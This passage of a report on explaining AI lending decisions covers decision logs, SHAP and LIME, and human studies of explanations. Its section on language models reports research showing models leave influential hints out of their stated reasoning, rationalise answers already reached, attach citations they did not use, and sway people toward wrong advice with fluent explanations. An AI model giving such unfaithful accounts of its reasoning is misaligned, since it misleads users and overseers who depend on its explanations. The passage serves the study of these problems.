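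*Mandato* (2026) proposes a compromise: logging a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself. If the applicant later produces her payslip, staff can check that it is the document the system received. But they cannot replay the decision from a hash, and a simple value is easy to guess from a plain hash. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this as long as that value stays secret.

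Another option is to keep the full data for a limited time and then erase it without breaking the chain. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover summaries of the content and the decisions, while the personal data sits in separate encrypted fields. When the retention period ends, the software clears those fields and logs the erasure. An auditor can still verify that a decision happened, but nobody can replay it.

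A decision can be reconstructed only until its records are deleted. The lender has reason to keep the default model's full inputs for several years, because the law sets minimum retention periods and borrowers may default long after the decision. It might delete the assistant's messages after a few months, except those connected to a complaint. But an applicant who discovers a year later that the assistant misled her would then have only her own copy of the messages as evidence.

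Access needs similar limits. Loan officers need to see their own cases, auditors need to read many cases without being able to change them, and people should not be able to delete entries from a log that records their work. According to VDE's summary of the international draft, outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging who exports records.

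### Testing a log by replaying decisions

The best way to test a log is to replay past decisions from it. A data scientist picks 50 decisions at random, loads the recorded version of the model with its recorded settings, and feeds in the stored inputs. A replay fails if anything needed is missing or if the score, recommendation or explanation differs from the record.

Fifty successes out of 50 are less reassuring than they sound. If 6% of all records were faulty, the chance of drawing 50 good ones in a row would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. A perfect result is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of roughly 6%. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of successful replays, which gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when there are no failures:

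3 / 50 = 0.06.

Over 50,000 applications, a 6% failure rate would leave 3,000 decisions the lender could not reconstruct. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 successful replays. The data scientist should also draw the sample from letters and loan accounts rather than from the log, because a sample from the log cannot include decisions that were never logged.

Language models are harder to replay. Some accept a seed, a number that controls their random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. For the assistant, a fairer test is whether a colleague can tell from the trace alone what the applicant asked, which documents the model received and what the applicant saw.

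### Common failures

When a replay fails, the cause is often a missing version. A team may log the version of the model but not of the code that prepares its data, or it may overwrite the old model when it installs a new one. If the system comes from an outside provider that has retired the version it ran in November, the lender cannot rerun the decision, however good its own records are. The contract therefore needs to require the provider to keep old versions for a set time or to replay cases on request.

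Logs also often lack outcomes. The loan default model's scores are stored in one database and repayment histories in another, and nobody can compare predicted defaults with actual ones unless both databases use the same application numbers. Outcomes take years to arrive, so a missing application number may go unnoticed until it is too late to add it.

Developers mostly write logs for their own purposes. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public software projects whose developers had shown some concern for privacy, fairness, explainability or safety. In a sample of 340 logging commands, 73% recorded general information such as debugging messages, 14% recorded training settings and 5% recorded measures of performance. Foalem and colleagues conclude that developers do not log measures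 of fairness, privacy or explainability. Public projects may not be representative of private systems such as a bank's, and a debugging message can still help an investigator. Even so, auditors will probably be unable to answer their questions from the logs that developers already keep.

Logs can also go unread. Foalem and colleagues surveyed practitioners, but only 22 people replied, 0.8% of those invited. When asked whether their logging supported responsible-AI principles, one answered, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing." The lender can reduce this risk by naming a person to run the replay test every quarter and report the result to a manager who can pay for repairs.

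### Evidence that logs help

No known controlled study compares organisations with and without decision logs. The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who asked three AI models to investigate coding agents' runs. The models named the fault the agent had been dealing with in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs when given the agent's log, but none did so in more than 17% of runs when given only the finished code. A majority of human readers also named the fault in 11 of 14 tasks.

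The same readers were poor at noticing when a log had been altered. The model that best told altered logs from genuine ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the genuine ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the genuine ones. The models also overestimated how much of their evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the percentages may not apply to loan decisions. The results still suggest that an investigator with a log will learn much more about what happened than one without, but will often fail to notice tampering.

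Evidence from real incidents is more limited. To illustrate what investigators would look for, Ojewale and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases: a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and a clinic whose note-writing software may have caused missed follow-ups. In both, a log would let investigators establish which version was running and who had approved it. As noted earlier, auditors struggle to get sound data, and good logs could supply it if organisations shared them.

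Logging probably helps mainly with transparency. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their cause, so it cannot by itself explain a refusal. None of this research measures whether logging makes outcomes fairer.

### Skills and user cost

Setting up a log is ordinary software work. The demonstration tool from Ojewale and colleagues attaches to a model's training program with a few lines of code, and managers can record approvals by answering a series of prompts. Deciding what to log is harder because it requires someone who understands the model, someone who handles complaints and someone who knows privacy law. Replaying old decisions needs a data scientist who can rebuild past versions of the software. At ten minutes a case, checking a sample of 50 takes about a day.

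Logging also uses storage and can slow a system down, according to the international draft. For the lender, storage is a minor expense. If each of the assistant's 300,000 traces a year took up 20 kilobytes, they would total 6 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

The larger drawback is the effect on the people in the records. The sample record shows that Officer 17 spent 108 seconds on the case. This figure helps an auditor judge whether officers really review the recommendations. But a manager could also use it to rank officers by speed, and an officer who expects this has a reason to hurry. The lender can reduce the pressure by telling staff what it records and barring the use of review times in performance ratings.

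Applicants may not realise how much the lender keeps. Someone explaining a missed payment to the assistant might mention a divorce or an illness, and the trace would preserve it. A second record outside the agent's software adds another copy of such details, so Zhao recommends limiting it to the fields needed for the check. For instance, the mail system can confirm that a refusal letter went out by storing only the application number and the time.

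## Producing an explanation of a model's decision

A log can show that the lender's model put an applicant's chance of default at 31%, but not why. To explain the estimate, the lender can use a model simple enough for a person to read, so that the calculation is the explanation. Or it can use a complex model and then run a separate tool to estimate which inputs mattered. The tool's output is a post hoc explanation.

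### The case for readable models

Logistic regression, the traditional model in lending, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is more flexible because it learns a separate curve for each input, showing for example how risk falls as income rises, and adds up the values from the curves. An analyst can print the curves and see what each input contributed. XGBoost, a widely used complex model, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree can combine several inputs, so no single curve shows how income affects the prediction.

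Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should use a complex model if a readable one performs equally well. One of her arguments is that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model completely. If it did, it would be an equivalent, readable model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

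An explanation can predict a model's output well and still name the wrong inputs. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not have used race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could have produced the same pattern.

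Complex models also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a model of three rules, which the CORELS algorithm learned from data. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In Broward County, Florida, they had similar error rates to COMPAS.

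Some philosophers argue that an explanation can be acceptable without being completely accurate. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists deliberately distort reality in their models and still learn from them, so the task is to separate legitimate simplifications from deceptive ones. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate. But a simplification is harmless only if it keeps what the reader needs. A refusal letter can leave out a minor factor and still help the applicant, but if it names the wrong factor, she may try to fix something that made no difference to the decision.

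Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, share Rudin's doubts about post hoc tools, but note that readable models are hard to build for text and images. They would trust a complex system that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and the benefits and harms it produces are ethically justifiable. Doctors trust paracetamol on similar grounds, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. This is a sensible test of whether the lender should use its model, but even if the model passed, a refused applicant would not learn that the software had misread her income.

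### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin's rule applies only where a readable model performs equally well. She maintains that this is common with structured data, meaning tables with interpretable columns such as income and age. Most comparisons in lending use AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

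| What the models predicted | Readable model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Default on US loans from Lending Club | Logistic regression 0.665, EBM 0.674 | XGBoost 0.669 |
| Default on credit cards in Taiwan | Logistic regression 0.719 | XGBoost 0.775 |
| Owning a bank account in East Africa | Logistic regression 0.854 | XGBoost 0.873 |

The Lending Club figures come from *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025), and the others come from *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026). The gap in Taiwan is large. Given 100 pairs, each with one person who defaulted and one who repaid, XGBoost would rank about 78 correctly and logistic regression about 72. Logistic regression did worse still on company defaults in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*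 (2026). The average of its accuracy on firms that defaulted and its accuracy on firms that did not was 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These gaps all concern logistic regression, and more flexible readable models do better. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models, the family that includes the EBM, with seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.843 and CatBoost, a complex model, scored 0.844. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences within 0.005 as negligible. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well for structured data, if readable models include more than logistic regression. It may fail where an effect depends on three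 or more inputs at once, which an ordinary EBM cannot represent.

A data scientist will have to try several interpretable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven such models on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found no stable ranking among them.

Some models that are readable in principle are hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the patterns an EBM learns for pairs of inputs can be too irregular for people to check against what they know. Schwartz and colleagues found a pattern that was easy to read but made no financial sense, in which their EBM treated people with high salaries and small loans as riskier than people with low salaries and large loans. Leaving out all patterns for pairs of inputs lowered their performance measures by at most 0.4%, and ten inputs predicted default about as well as the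 original 87.

Kanziga and colleagues tested a compromise in which a readable scorecard makes a first estimate and a complex model corrects it. They calculated the share of each prediction that came from the scorecard, or its readable share. If the scorecard gave 24% and the correction added 7 points, the readable share would be 24 / 31, or 77%. On the Taiwan data, the combined model was as accurate as XGBoost, but the readable share was at least 90% for only 6% of people.

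In the East African data, the readable share fell below 70% more often for rural than for urban people (a gap of 18 percentage points), and more often for people with at most primary schooling than for those with more (32 points). The formula may account for part of these gaps, because a low first estimate makes the readable share small even when the correction is modest. But a lender that used such a model could give vaguer reasons to poorer applicants.

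The lender can test on its own data whether its complex model is more accurate than a simpler one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, adding complexity in steps and measuring the improvement at each step. If the complex model is clearly more accurate and the lender keeps it, the lender will need a post hoc tool to give applicants the reasons that the law requires.

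### Sharing out the score with SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most common tool for explaining a model's decision. SHAP produces a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. It calculates these shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds.

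Suppose the model predicts a 31% risk for an applicant with a low income and one missed payment, and the average predicted risk is 17%. For simplicity, suppose it also predicts 17% for an otherwise identical applicant with an ordinary income and no missed payment.

| Problems on the application | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 17% |
| Low income only | 21% |
| Missed payment only | 23% |
| Both | 31% |

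Low income alone adds 4 points and a missed payment alone adds 6, but together they add 14. The extra 4 points appear only when both problems are present, so it is unclear which of them should get the credit. SHAP introduces the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds:

- If income comes first, it adds 4 points and the missed payment then adds 10.
- If the missed payment comes first, it adds 6 points and income then adds 8.
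- Income's attribution is (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 points, and the missed payment's is (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 points.

The attributions add up to the full difference, since 17 + 6 + 8 = 31. For any number of inputs n, the attribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

S is a set of inputs that does not include j, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only those inputs. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The second is how much adding j to S changes the prediction. The sum runs over every possible S. With two inputs there are two possible sets, each with a weight of one half, which gives the averages above.

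Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing credit for a prediction among a model's inputs has a certain set of desirable properties, one of which is that the attributions add up to the prediction. The proof gives SHAP a principled basis, but it does not show that these attributions are what a refused applicant needs to know.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because n inputs form 2ⁿ possible sets. Ten inputs give 1,024 sets, and the 87 inputs in the Lending Club data give more than 10²⁶. Kernel SHAP works with any model and estimates the attributions from a sample of sets. It assumes that the inputs are independent, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022). Tree SHAP works only with models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost, and uses their structure to run much faster.

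### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, an older tool, fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. It makes many altered copies of an application, gets the complex model's score for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The linear model's coefficients for the inputs are the explanation. Babic and colleagues compare the linear model to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and departs from it elsewhere. The explanation for one applicant may therefore not hold for another.

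LIME's result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For the applicant at 31%, a linear model that weights all four rows of the table equally attributes 6 points to income and 8 to the missed payment, the same as SHAP. If LIME leaves out the row least like her, in which she has neither problem, it attributes 8 points to income and 10 to the missed payment.

Attributions are a poor guide to which changes would reverse a decision. A counterfactual explanation names such a change, like the €300 cut in monthly debt payments in the earlier letter. For the applicant at 31%, the missed payment has the largest attribution, so a loan officer might advise her to reapply once it has dropped off her credit record. But removing it alone would leave her at 21%, and an ordinary income alone would leave her at 23%, both still above the 20% cut-off. She would need both changes to reach 17%, and she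 cannot undo the missed payment.

Software can search the other inputs for a more practical change. Suppose it finds that asking for €6,000 instead of €9,000 would have lowered her risk to 19%. Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by entering the smaller amount, but they cannot confirm an attribution with a single run.

Rudin does not think counterfactual explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions. Software usually looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but what counts as small differs from person to person. One applicant can easily pay off $1,000 of debt, while another would find it easier to work more hours. The lender can partly address this by offering several options and leaving out anything the applicant cannot change, such as age. A counterfactual explanation also goes out of date. If the lender retrains its model in spring, an applicant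 who spent the winter making the suggested changes could be refused again.

### Checking an explanation

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that post hoc explanations can suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test. The lender should likewise test its explanations before it puts them in letters.

The most basic check is for fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. SHAP's attributions add up to the score by design, so their doing so is not evidence of fidelity. A better test is to change the inputs listed in an explanation and compare the model's new score with the one the explanation implies. The version of LIME that gave 8 and 10 points implies a risk of 31 − 18 = 13% for an applicant with neither problem. The model's actual score is 17%, so the explanation is off by 4 percentage points.

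A data scientist could test the explanations for 200 loan refusals by replacing the input each explanation ranked highest with a typical value, then doing the same with an input it ranked low. If changing the low-ranked input often moves the score more, the lender should not send out those explanations.

An explanation should also be stable, which means that irrelevant changes should not alter it. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 credit card accounts from Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang then used SHAP to rank each model's 79 inputs by overall importance.

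The top of the ranking barely changed, with the customer's credit limit first in 96 of the 100 models. The middle varied much more. One input, which recorded whether the customer had carried over a balance in August 2005, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Overall agreement between the rankings was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so average agreement can be high even when some inputs are unstable. Lin and Wang warn against relying on such inputs in refusal letters. However, their rankings cover all customers together, and the reasons for one person's refusal could be more or less stable. Kanziga and colleagues cite earlier research in which small changes to the data or sampling materially changed individual explanations.

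Two tools can also explain the same decision differently, as SHAP and LIME did above. Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, calls this one of the biggest problems for such methods. It doesn't always happen, though. When Schwartz and colleagues ranked the inputs of a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and an EBM, each with a different method, the top ten were largely the same. When explanations conflict, the lender can change the disputed inputs and see which ones change the score. It should not simply pick the explanation that is easiest to defend.

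When inputs are correlated, an explanation tool cannot easily separate their effects. Schwartz and colleagues note that SHAP sometimes splits the attribution between two such inputs, and sometimes gives one a positive attribution and the other a negative one. If the lender's model used both monthly pay and yearly income, SHAP might split the 6 points for low income into 3 and 3, and a less important reason worth 4 points would then rank above both. Kernel SHAP also combines inputs as if they were unrelated, so it may score an imaginary applicant who earns €1,000 a month and repays €2,000. The model's scores for such applicants mean little because it was not trained on any. Schwartz and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations and dropping one input from a closely related pair, unless it is among the most important.

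An explanation compares the applicant with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the reasons it gives. Compared with the average risk of 17%, her low income adds 6 percentage points and her missed payment adds 8. If the lender instead compares her with people on low incomes who have not missed a payment, whose risk is 21%, the missed payment adds 10 points and income adds none. Both calculations are correct, but a letter based on the second would not mention income. The lender should therefore choose one baseline for all applicants and store it in the decision record.

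### When a language model explains itself

SHAP and LIME suit models with a fixed set of inputs. Language models instead produce text that looks like an explanation. Many write out reasoning steps before they answer, some cite documents, and almost all will give reasons for an answer if a user asks.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

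Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times after a hint in words. (The sixth type only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis.) Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 69.7% of cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint made a big difference:

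| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model itself had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained it through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on the judging method. A second method, which searched for keywords first and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall figure at 82.6% and the figure for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement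 and model updates may explain the difference.

Users often see only the final answer, which is much less likely than the reasoning to mention the hint. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in the answer in only 28.6%. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that keeps the answer but deletes the reasoning would lose most of the evidence.

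*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. Reasoning can also mention a hint that had no influence, for instance while checking an answer the model had already reached. Both points are fair. A loan officer's note, for example, can be honest and still leave out something that influenced her decision. But what she left out, such as a remark about the applicant's neighbourhood, may be what matters most to the applicant.

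Other experiments investigate the cause of a model's answer directly. *Thought Branches* (2025) reruns a model from different points in its reasoning to locate the sentences through which a hint changes the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some reach an answer early but keep generating reasoning as if they were still working it out.

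All these experiments used quiz or exam questions and deliberately misleading hints, so their percentages will not carry over to lending, but the method will. Suppose the lender had a language model read applicants' letters and flag those that suggest a risk. A data scientist could add the sentence "A colleague thinks this applicant is unreliable" to 500 old letters, count how many flags change, and see how often the model's stated reasoning mentions the colleague.

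A citation needs different checks. If the assistant tells a self-employed applicant to send two years of accounts and links to a page of the lending policy, staff can open the page and see whether it requires that. This shows whether the source supports the answer, but not whether the model used it, because a model may produce an answer from its training and attach a plausible link. Staff can test this by removing or editing the passage and asking again. If the edited passage requires only one year and the assistant still answers two, the passage did not determine the answer. The trace also helps because it lists the passages the software retrieved, so a cited page that is missing from it is suspect.

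*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-explanation as a justification that a model produces for its own output. A language model writes one when someone asks why it gave an answer. The justification is new text and may merely sound reasonable. Suppose the model writes that it flagged a letter because of a gap in employment. The data scientist can delete the gap from the letter and run the model again several times. If the flag remains, the gap was not decisive. The lender should not copy a self-explanation into a refusal letter without this test.

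### Skill and computing time

A data scientist can produce SHAP values with a few lines of code, but using them well is much harder. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey in which organisations often used explanations to find faults in a model rather than showing them to users. Specialists can work with a rough explanation because they can investigate further, which an applicant who receives only a decision letter cannot do.

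Trained people misread these tools too. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, ProPublica's analysts mistook a property of their own model for a property of the one they were studying. The lender could test its staff by showing them the attributions of 6 and 8 for the applicant at 31%. Anyone who concludes that removing the missed payment would get her approved has misunderstood them. Readable models require a different skill, because someone who knows lending has to notice when a curve makes no sense. Rudin also concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them.

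With a readable model, the explanation takes almost no extra computing time, because the contributions are part of the score. The EBM in the heart-disease study scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds. Training takes more time, and Billa and colleagues found that models designed to be as small as possible took significantly longer to train. Among complex models, those built from trees take the least computing time to explain, because of Tree SHAP.

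LIME and Kernel SHAP can be slow because they run the model many times for each case. If LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of each application, explaining the lender's 22,520 recommended refusals a year takes about 113 million predictions. A model as fast as that EBM would make these predictions in about two minutes. TabICL, a large model for tables in the same study, took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor to score the 88,413 people, and at that rate a year's explanations would take 17 days. Searching for a counterfactual explanation also takes many runs, but checking the result takes only one.

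Stated reasoning takes time whether or not anyone reads it, because the model has to generate it before answering. In Young's experiment, its typical length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model. Checking the reasoning was cheap by comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging all 10,276 cases for $48.99, about half a cent each.

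## Testing whether explanations help the people who read them

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it. A loan officer may learn that low income added 6 percentage points to an applicant's risk and still accept the same mistaken refusals as before. Researchers test for this by comparing people who see an explanation with people who see only the AI's recommendation.

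### Four effects and how to measure them

An explanation might improve people's understanding of a model, their trust in it, the accuracy of their decisions, or how appropriately they rely on it.

The best test of whether people understand a model is whether they can predict what it will do. Asking them whether they understand it is easier but less reliable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of clinicians. In one of them, 27 ophthalmologists' ratings of their own understanding often did not match what they had actually understood.

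Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, of which 24 relied entirely on participants' reports of their own trust and 12 never defined trust.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out to be right. It can stay the same while people's reliance on the AI changes, so researchers measure reliance separately. In 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis examined, participants decided alone first and then again after seeing the AI's advice. If there are only two options, the informative cases are those in which the participant and the AI disagree at first:

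| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held firm against bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave way to bad advice |

Suppose an officer judges 100 old applications. The officer and the model are both right in 60 and both wrong in 10. Only the model is right in 20, and only the officer is right in the other 10. Without explanations, the officer accepts the model's correct advice in 12 of the 20 cases and rejects its wrong advice in 3 of the 10, ending with 60 + 12 + 3 = 75 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts the correct advice in 15 cases but never rejects the wrong advice, and again gets 75 right. Accuracy has not changed, but the officer no longer catches any of the model's mistakes.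 Researchers call accepting a wrong AI recommendation overreliance.

### What an explanation adds to a recommendation

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 experiments in which people made yes-or-no decisions. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). But they did better than people who saw the prediction alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), in a comparison that involved 7,706 participants. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

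In the first example of an effect size, the standard deviation was 10 correct decisions per hundred. On that scale, an effect of 0.09 is just under one extra correct decision per hundred, or about 200 a year across the lender's 22,520 recommended refusals.

Even that estimate may be too optimistic. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its methods distorted the result. Some researchers, for instance, did not explain how they had assigned participants to groups, and others dropped participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, where it was not statistically significant. Only four studies were in the highest-risk group, but leaving them out lowers the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

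No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Refusal letters can still include counterfactuals, because their purpose there is to tell applicants what they could change.

Haag concludes that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, which may be true, but the data offer limited support for it. After Haag removed five outliers, the average effect was still 0.10, and the remaining results varied only slightly more than expected by chance. A benefit that is small almost everywhere would produce the same pattern. The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after deciding, so it cannot show whether explanations work better as training.

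### Why feedback may matter

A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone used a stricter standard. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse, and explanations did not change this. In the example above, the officer gets 70 applications right alone and 75 with the model's help, but the model gets 80 right by itself.

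Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and argue that most gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment consisted of one session of 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies included outcome feedback, which means telling a decision-maker afterwards what the right answer was. Their results, in standard deviations, were as follows:

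| Conditions | Joint performance compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, no feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All studies, feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback could make explanations useful by showing people which ones to believe. An officer who learns that the model was wrong about several self-employed applicants can start to doubt explanations that cite irregular income. Without feedback, people can't tell a persuasive explanation for a wrong recommendation from one for a right recommendation. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

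The −0.31 figure measures people who had explanations against the better of the human and the AI working alone. It does not mean that explanations made people perform worse than they would have without them, so it is compatible with Haag's small positive effect.

The link with feedback is also only a correlation. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so the comparison is between different experiments. Those with feedback may have used easier tasks, more motivated participants, or tasks at which people outperformed the AI, where Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did well. When Berger and colleagues controlled for the other study characteristics from the original meta-analysis one at a time, the direction of the result held in all 12 versions. This makes it less likely that one of those characteristics explains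 the link, but characteristics that nobody recorded still could. The estimate for explanations with feedback also rests on just 24 of the 370 results.

### Explanations and trust

Many organisations hope that explanations will make people trust their systems. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation does not show which causes which, since people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more highly.

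In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI also used its explanations more often, although the correlation was weak (0.26). Those who consulted the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. A lender that wants officers to check recommendations should therefore put the applicant's payslip and letter next to the explanation.

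Most developers of explanation methods test none of the four effects. Suh and colleagues found human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers, and 13 of those did not report how many people took part. Many of the studies simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with a plainly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

### Explanations in conversation

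A chatbot could let officers ask about anything they don't understand. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Each of the other four groups could also consult one tool: a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, a chatbot with fixed menus, a version of that chatbot that asked users to re-examine their reasons, or a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4.

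| Group | Correct decisions | Accepted good advice | Held firm against bad advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chatbot that questioned reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out, and the differences were not statistically significant. People using the GPT-4 chatbot took the most time and were least able to resist bad advice.

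According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots improved understanding, but the hypothesis test did not support this. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot were worse than the other groups at naming the inputs that mattered most to the model. He and colleagues suggest that fluent explanations give people an illusion of understanding. Newer language models may explain better, but they may also be more persuasive when the advice is wrong.

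In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on an AI mainly when its prediction was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. Explanations also did not improve accuracy in the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose.

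### Experiments with clinicians

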